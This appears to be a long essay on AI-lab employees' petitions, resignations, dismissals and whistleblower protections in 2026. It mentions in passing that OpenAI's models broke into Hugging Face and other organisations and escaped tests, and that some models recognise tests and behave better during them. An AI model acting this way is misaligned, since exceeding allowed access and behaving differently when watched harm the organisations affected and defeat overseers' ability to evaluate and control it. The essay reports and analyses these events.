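Many of the signers were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google, also signed, as did Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September.

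The statement had 1,134 signatures late on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy of the website from 29 July shows 1,171, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the same day. By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

So about 86% of the people on the 2 August list had signed by the end of the first day. The organisers had probably gathered most of those signatures before publication, since Bloomberg first reported that the letter was circulating. If each signature encouraged the next, as in Granovetter's model, most of that encouragement happened out of public view. Launching with a thousand names also spared later signers the worry of being among the first.

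Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signers on the evening of 28 July with each company's staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The last share is probably too high, because some of the 199 worked in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. All three shares are far below Centola's 25%, but the comparison means little. His confederates were the only people in their groups who wanted a change, whereas many employees who agreed with the statement may not have heard of it by that evening.

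A better comparison is OpenAI in November 2023, when about 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter demanding Sam Altman's return. That letter concerned their own jobs and shares, and they had to decide within days. Far fewer people will sign a request about international governance, even when their employer supports it.

The public list contained 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones on 28 July, when akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy. Anonymity lets nervous people add to the total, but it does less to encourage nearby colleagues, who can't tell who agrees. The list gives an employer for each anonymous signer, but outsiders have to trust that the organisers checked this.

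If the organisers of a workplace petition ask people to confirm their signatures from a work email address, the emails prove where the signers work but also leave a record that the employer may be able to read. An organiser who promises anonymity should tell people before they sign how their employment will be checked and who will see their names.

### The companies behind the petition

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. According to Axios, Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language. The signers were therefore not defying their employers the way OpenAI's staff did over the super PAC. A junior Anthropic researcher who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, which takes little courage. But the companies' support also made it hard for anyone in Washington to dismiss the signers as a few disgruntled employees.

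Signing may have been harder at Meta, where 62 people had signed by the evening of 28 July. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took the opposite side. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he objects that talk about AI is "so filled with doom" and argues that safety comes from a balance of power rather than from restricting superintelligence to a few institutions. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Zuckerberg fears a small group of gatekeepers, while Amodei and the petition's supporters fear that powerful abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them.

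Platformer points out that Zuckerberg's proposals, such as building data centres faster, also closely match Meta's commercial interests. Critics accuse the other side of self-interest too. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers.

The complaint grew louder when AI companies asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they could slow down together. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out. *How to Govern the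 Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse but also proposes a way to structure safety talks.

These critics have a point about the exemption, because companies legally allowed to agree to slow down could also use the agreement to protect their lead. But *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools, not an exemption, and a limit on frontier development would restrain the biggest labs first. An employee can sign for honest reasons and still help their employer get a favourable rule. A petition would be less open to this charge if it said that someone other than the labs should set the limits.

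The letter's effect on policy is uncertain. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as in November 2023, and that this one would fail because the US government doesn't want to share control of AI with international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that policymakers know they can't judge the subject themselves, so a credible public statement gives them cover to act. Congressman Josh Gottheimer announced his support on 4 August (Gottheimer, 2026, *STATEMENT*). By mid-September Amodei and Altman agreed that AI development needed to slow, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes putting this into practice as harder.

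### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

The petition appeared a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Altman called the break-in "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Semafor. Mowshowitz had thought it was too early to force the labs to slow down, but after the break-in he wrote that OpenAI might need to halt and fix its models.

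The break-in doesn't fully explain the petition, which doesn't mention it. Anthropic had already said in June that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" (Philstar, 2026). On 16 July, five days before OpenAI's disclosure, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of the leading labs were converging on regulation. David Krueger, the machine-learning professor who had called extinction a taboo subject, told Nolan that many signers probably felt "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to".

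The earlier studies showed that essays and talks had rarely persuaded experts. One advantage of the break-in may be that everyone in the industry heard about it in the same week. Someone who read *Superintelligence* in 2014 couldn't tell which colleagues had also read it or agreed with it. After 21 July, an engineer could bring up the break-in at lunch without admitting to a belief about extinction. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. The break-in may already have established some of that knowledge, but this is an interpretation, since nobody appears to have asked the signers what they would have done without the break-in.

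It also gave politicians an example to cite, as Gottheimer did when he backed the petition and mentioned the models that had escaped and hacked real organisations. Advocates can't predict an incident and shouldn't hope for one, but they can have a modest, specific proposal ready for when one makes colleagues want to talk.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", from February 2026, carried more risk for its signers. The Pentagon wanted permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, and Anthropic refused. The signers, employees of Google and OpenAI, urged their own leaders to refuse as well. They argued that the Pentagon could play the companies off against each other only while employees didn't know where the others stood, and they meant the letter to let them know.

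More than 200 people had signed the open letter by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total was close to a thousand after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

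Unlike *Pacing the Frontier*, this letter gained most of its signatures in public. That fits Granovetter's model, in which each signature makes it easier for the next person to sign, but the news coverage and anger at the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic could have produced the same growth. The signers were also asking their employers to turn down a powerful customer, so they couldn't count on their chief executives' support.

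People who disagree about extinction risk could all sign it. A researcher who studies surveillance and one who fears losing control of AI both have reason to oppose weapons that kill without human oversight. An advocate who wants allies among colleagues working on present harms might do better to propose a shared request like this than to try to convert them.

### Signing only if others do

A conditional pledge can rescue a stalled petition. In the group where the second colleague needed two others to go first, only one person signed, though all ten would have been happy to sign together. If each of them privately tells an organiser, "I'll sign if all ten of us do", the organiser can publish all ten names at once. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use the same principle when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

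Some campaigners against superhuman AI have adopted the idea. Supporters of Soares and Yudkowsky ask people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge. In an office, the promise could be as small as attending a discussion if five others come.

Conditional pledges have problems. If the target is too high, nobody acts, and if it is too low, it doesn't protect people who are afraid of standing out. The organiser's list of names could leak. People also break their pledges. By 2016, 20,000 libertarians had pledged to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed up, but far fewer moved. Adding a signature is easier than moving across the country or resigning, so a pledge to sign should be more reliable.

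The AI companies have the same problem as the ten colleagues, except that none of them has a threshold of zero, since each says it can't slow down alone. Philstar reports Anthropic's view that a real pause would need several companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Such a pause would be a conditional pledge with inspections. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing such arrangements voluntarily, before the government got involved, but antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down.

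### Warnings that recruited builders

To worry someone about AI, an advocate usually has to convince them that it will be extraordinarily powerful, and some people who are convinced of that decide to build it. This is a serious objection to recruiting allies at all, and the history of the AI labs gives it some support.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades, had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor in the company, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky's institute ran.

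OpenAI's founders were also responding to the danger. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk, who already distrusted Google on safety, that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Five years later, some of OpenAI's staff left over safety and founded Anthropic, which became a competitor. Zuckerberg writes in *The Future is for Everyone* that he can't understand why people who believe such gloomy predictions "would rush to build that future". They usually answer that someone less careful would build it otherwise, but each lab founded for that reason gives the others one more competitor to worry about.

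This evidence doesn't show that the warnings made AI arrive sooner. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and he benefits from presenting an opponent as a helper. Hassabis was interested in AI long before 2010, and once neural networks began to work well, companies had plenty of commercial reasons to invest. The warnings may mostly have influenced who built AI and what they worried about.

They also produced people who want to slow it down. Of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first evening, 533 worked at Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about safety. A critic can reply that there would be less of a race to slow down if Anthropic didn't exist, and there is no way to test that. A lab founded to be careful may not stay careful, either. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* concludes that by the end of 2023 the vast majority of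 OpenAI's employees preferred working at a more traditional startup over the company's original vision of slow, cautious development.

The objection matters most when the listener could plausibly start or fund an AI company, such as a gifted engineer or a rich investor. It hardly applies to a clerk at a shipping firm. With an engineer or investor, an advocate should spend less time on how powerful AI will be and more on why nobody yet knows how to control it. The advocate can also ask what they would do if they became convinced. If the answer is "start a more responsible lab", the advocate can ask how that lab would avoid joining the race, and suggest a job testing models or working on regulation instead.

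## Speaking publicly, resigning and being dismissed

If an advocate has talked to colleagues, written to managers and signed a petition, and the company still does something they think is dangerous, they have to decide whether to keep arguing inside, go public or leave. The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes how people respond when an organisation they depend on gets worse. Exit means leaving, and voice means objecting, to those in charge or to the public, in the hope of changing something. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people try voice before exit.

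### What leaving and staying give up

Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality often leave first, although their complaints would have been the most effective. If the most worried researchers at a lab all resign, people who worry less will run its tests. But managers have more reason to listen to someone who could leave, especially a researcher whom rivals would hire.

One resignation rarely slows a lab down, though a mass resignation might. Resigning frees a person from work they think is wrong and may attract attention, but they lose their salary, their say in decisions and their access to information. What they know about unreleased models will be out of date within months.

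The drawbacks of staying are harder to see. Hirschman described how officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War became the administration's recognised dissenters. They could feel they had done their duty, but their colleagues discounted their arguments in advance because they knew what the dissenters would say. A safety researcher whose managers always listen politely and never change anything may be in the same position. This is easier to notice if the researcher has decided beforehand what would be a reason to leave, such as the company releasing a model without a test it had promised.

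Hirschman also pointed out that people can't fully leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. A researcher who quits a lab because AI might kill everyone is in as much danger as before. That is a reason to stay and argue, or to keep arguing after leaving. But it can also become an excuse for never resigning, if the lab seems to need responsible people more as it becomes more reckless.

### How often employers retaliate

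Retaliation is punishment by an employer or colleagues for raising a concern, ranging from exclusion to dismissal. Estimates of how common it is vary widely. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that protects federal employees from unfair treatment, surveyed them in 2010 for *Blowing the Whistle*. About a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit, found higher rates among Americans who had reported misconduct at work, 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have increased that much in three years, so some of the rise probably comes from differences in who answered and how they understood the question.

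In *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999), Rothschild and Miethe found that about two-thirds of the whistleblowers they studied lost their jobs or were forced to retire. They sought out whistleblowers instead of sampling employees at random, and people with dramatic stories are easier to find. The figure also relies on employees' own accounts. Employees may mistake a deserved bad review for retaliation, or miss retaliation that their employer has disguised as a review.

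Researchers know a little about what predicts retaliation. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran pooled 26 samples, with 18,781 people, and concluded that a person's circumstances, such as whether their supervisor supports them, predict retaliation better than their personal characteristics do. An advocate deciding whether to speak up would therefore do better to consider who would stand by them than whether they are brave enough.

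People who report wrongdoing outside their company seem to tend to change its practices more than those who report it internally, but they also seem to suffer more extensive retaliation. Dworkin and Baucus found this pattern in 33 cases in which employers had wrongfully dismissed people for reporting wrongdoing (*Internal vs. External Whistleblowers*, 1998). Those who had gone outside also had better evidence, which may explain part of their success.

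Most of this research concerns people who reported fraud, theft or other misconduct. An advocate who warns about AI often isn't accusing anyone of breaking a rule, which might make managers less defensive. But the advocate may also have less legal protection and no evidence as persuasive as a forged invoice.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates his post to Monday 7 September, while the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) dates it to the Tuesday.

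"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He criticised OpenAI's staff for underestimating the stakes and Anthropic's for racing anyway. He gave up unvested equity by leaving, so critics could not easily accuse him of acting for the money.

Then two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly confirmed part of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

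Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, said he was posting in a personal capacity. Nolan reports that Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In his view, researchers only have methods that can "nudge" AI towards better behaviour.

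Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people inside the labs fear extinction and can't yet prevent it, but neither said he fully agreed with Coxon, and both kept their jobs. Someone can accept what they confirmed and still think that a worried researcher does more good at Anthropic than outside it.

### What followed the resignation

Politicians responded quickly. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that by 15 September, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. The two had worked together on AI legislation since 2023, so Coxon may have given them an opportunity to act on views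 they already held.

Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies. The council was considering a package of AI safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Executives responded too. Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down so that researchers could develop safeguards. President Trump called such proposals a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China. On 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

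Nobody can tell how much of this Coxon caused. The Hugging Face break-in and the July petition had already put pressure on the companies, and NPR reports that the break-in contributed to his decision to resign. Both companies kept developing more powerful models. His resignation gave him an audience few employees have, but there is no sign that it made Anthropic stop anything.

### Why his colleagues spoke up

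Earlier resignations had not drawn this kind of open support from senior staff who stayed. Hubinger and Marks used their names, but when current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter in June 2024 asking for the right to warn the public, those still at OpenAI signed anonymously.

One likely reason is that Hubinger and Marks could support Coxon's account of the danger without endorsing his accusation against Anthropic. Anthropic has always presented itself as the lab most worried about safety, so an employee who says that AI could kill everyone is repeating the company's reason for existing. Coxon's accusation was similar to the one Jan Leike made when he left OpenAI in 2024, that safety had taken a back seat to products. A colleague who endorsed Leike's statement would have been accusing their own managers of neglect.

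Coxon had also said that Anthropic's staff understood the risk. Telling those who stayed that they didn't would probably have annoyed them. He criticised their reasoning about the race instead, which leaves more room for a friendly reply.

Timing probably mattered as well. After *Pacing the Frontier*, Hubinger and Marks knew that many colleagues shared at least some of their concern. They could also cite models that had broken out of tests and into real companies, as Marks did. Both men were also senior, which tends to make objecting less risky.

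These explanations all fit what happened, and two cases are too few to show which matters most. If the main reason is the company's mission, employees elsewhere are unlikely to get the same support. If the summer's events matter more, a resignation at OpenAI or Google might now get a similar response.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had invited to examine the incident independently. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

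OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust that its work requires (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it added that it had reached this conclusion after "a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company told NPR that each had violated policy more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

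The researchers published their own account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and in separate posts online. The table below gives the reason each researcher says OpenAI gave them, and their response.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
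| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accident within minutes |

Both sides agree that Korbak talked to METR, Balesni shared material outside the company, and Wang opened an executive's email. They disagree about whether the rules allowed this. OpenAI says its policies are clear. Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". Someone with access to the policies as they stood in August and the messages to METR could probably settle much of the argument.

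OpenAI has not published that evidence. It may have good reasons, since describing a former employee's misconduct in detail could lead to a lawsuit or reveal the information the company wants to protect. But outsiders have to take its word. They also have only the researchers' word for what OpenAI told them, because Korbak says he received nothing in writing. METR, which saw at least Korbak's side of the correspondence, declined to comment to NPR.

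The researchers also deny leaking a story to *The Information*, a more serious charge that they say colleagues were discussing. On 1 September the technology news site had published an article about concerns over how well people could monitor OpenAI's Astra model. Korbak and colleagues write that they don't know who leaked it. They had been trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor, and they say the article undermined that work. That gives them a plausible reason not to have leaked the story, though it doesn't prove that they didn't.

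### Whether the dismissals silence others

Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They argue that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone dismissed, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang warned online that those who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

OpenAI answered with an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." According to NPR, the research leader also strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations that OpenAI give outside auditors the access it had promised, keep its most capable models monitorable, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers under clear rules.

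The dismissals could frighten people even if OpenAI was right to make them. Employees who can't see the evidence don't know which conduct broke the rules, so cautious ones will avoid anything similar. For someone working on safety, that could mean telling an outside auditor less. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three cases by publishing examples of what staff may share with auditors and stating who can approve it.

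The evidence for a chilling effect comes mainly from the people OpenAI dismissed, who have an obvious interest in the matter. Other employees seem to have kept talking, at least to journalists. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises a 24 November Axios report of a rift between researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios based its report on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with discussions inside the two companies. If some of those people were employees, fear had not silenced them, although frightened employees might well prefer talking to a reporter who protects their names to talking to their manager.

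According to that summary, researchers and executives disagree about how fast AI should develop and whether people can be sure of controlling it. Some specialists think people can keep control even as models become much more capable. Others want to pause the training of new models. They worry most about unreleased models, and about models that recognise a test and behave better during it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had warned about this in September.

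Marks claims that senior people worry more, which fits poorly with a simple division between worried researchers and complacent managers. Executives may share the fear but draw a different conclusion from it, as Coxon said Anthropic's staff did. After Anthropic's stock market debut in November, Amodei said that speed and safety need not conflict, and promised not to speed up training until the company was confident enough that its models were safe. An employee who wants a pause could reasonably ask him how confident the company has to be and who decides whether it is.

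### The "right to warn" and OpenAI's exit terms

Disputes about what AI employees may say began well before these dismissals. In 2024, OpenAI asked departing researchers to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

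Kokotajlo and 12 others signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" that June. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

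The signers said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report something illegal. Many of the risks they feared did not involve breaking a law. For example, a researcher who thinks the next model could escape control may not be able to name a law that the company has broken.

Another case at OpenAI shows how hard retaliation is to prove. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. For the same reason, outsiders can't assume that the company is lying.

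### What the law protects now

California has gone further than most American states. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a "catastrophic" risk or a breach of SB 53 to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the people who use it informed.

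The law has large gaps. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The special protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not qualify. That protection doesn't cover telling a journalist. The largest developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who sees the company skip a promised test has a specific breach to report, which is easier than reporting a danger.

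In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. People can report to their employer or go directly to the authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a confidential channel for this. The directive also protects people who disclose a breach publicly, such as to the press, if they have reported it to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

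The directive protects people who report lawbreaking, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. However, the AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so ignoring a serious danger could break the law. The directive may be little help to an engineer dismissed by an American company in San Francisco.

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with support from both parties on 15 May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A draft from Rep. Obernolte's office that month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section on retaliation. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote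 on 20 August.

Grassley's bill would protect employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. They could report it to a manager with the power to act, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress. To win a case, they would first have to show only that their report contributed to the retaliation. A court could reinstate them with double back pay, and an employer could not use a confidentiality agreement against a protected report.

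Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but list several weaknesses. The bill covers a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it, and it doesn't define that phrase. An employer could point to almost any response, such as a new committee, and argue that the employee had no protection. The bill also doesn't protect public disclosure and leaves the treatment of unvested equity unclear. Nor does it address visas, which matters because a foreign employee in the United States who loses a job may have only 60 days to find another or leave the country.

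Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would clearly have helped the people in this autumn's disputes. Coxon spoke to the public, and neither measure protects that. Korbak and Balesni spoke to outside safety groups, which are not protected channels either, though both men say this was part of their work and don't describe it as whistleblowing. Grassley's bill would probably not cover METR's staff, because they are not employees or contractors of the lab they examine. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover anyone who gets access from a company under a written agreement.

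### Before going outside

Someone thinking of going public should first separate opinions from information. Saying "I think this company is being reckless" reveals no secret, but publishing an unreleased model's test results probably does. Before copying a document or sending anything to a personal account, they should read their contract, the confidentiality policy and any equity agreement with a lawyer who represents employees, to learn what the company can punish. Even someone with a good case can lose their job, and perhaps the case, because of how they collected the evidence.

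The advocate should next establish which recipients they can report to with legal protection. A report to a regulator may be protected even if posting the same words online is not. An employee who has already told a journalist can't undo that by filing a report afterwards. The advocate should also write down whom they told inside the company, when, and what happened, because a later claim of retaliation may depend on the order of events.

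When someone leaks a story anonymously, colleagues who had raised the same concern become the obvious suspects and may be blamed for a disclosure they knew nothing about. Korbak, Wang and Balesni felt they had to deny being the source of *The Information*'s article. A disclosure can also harm customers if it describes a weakness the company has not fixed.

Suppose Marta refuses Ruth's request and switches the AI agent on, and Ruth then wants to post her memo online. Posting it would show attackers that the company has no alert for when the agent acts outside its task. It would also name Owen as the person who checked the figures. SB 53 doesn't cover Ruth, because her company only uses AI. If she works in Britain, the law there sets much stricter conditions for going public than for telling her employer or a regulator.

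Ruth's best evidence concerns customers' data, so sending it to the data protection regulator is more suitable than posting it online. The regulator can investigate whether the agent is changing records without proper safeguards, but it won't assess whether AI might kill everyone. Ruth should consider warning Owen before she sends anything, because Marta will recognise his figures.
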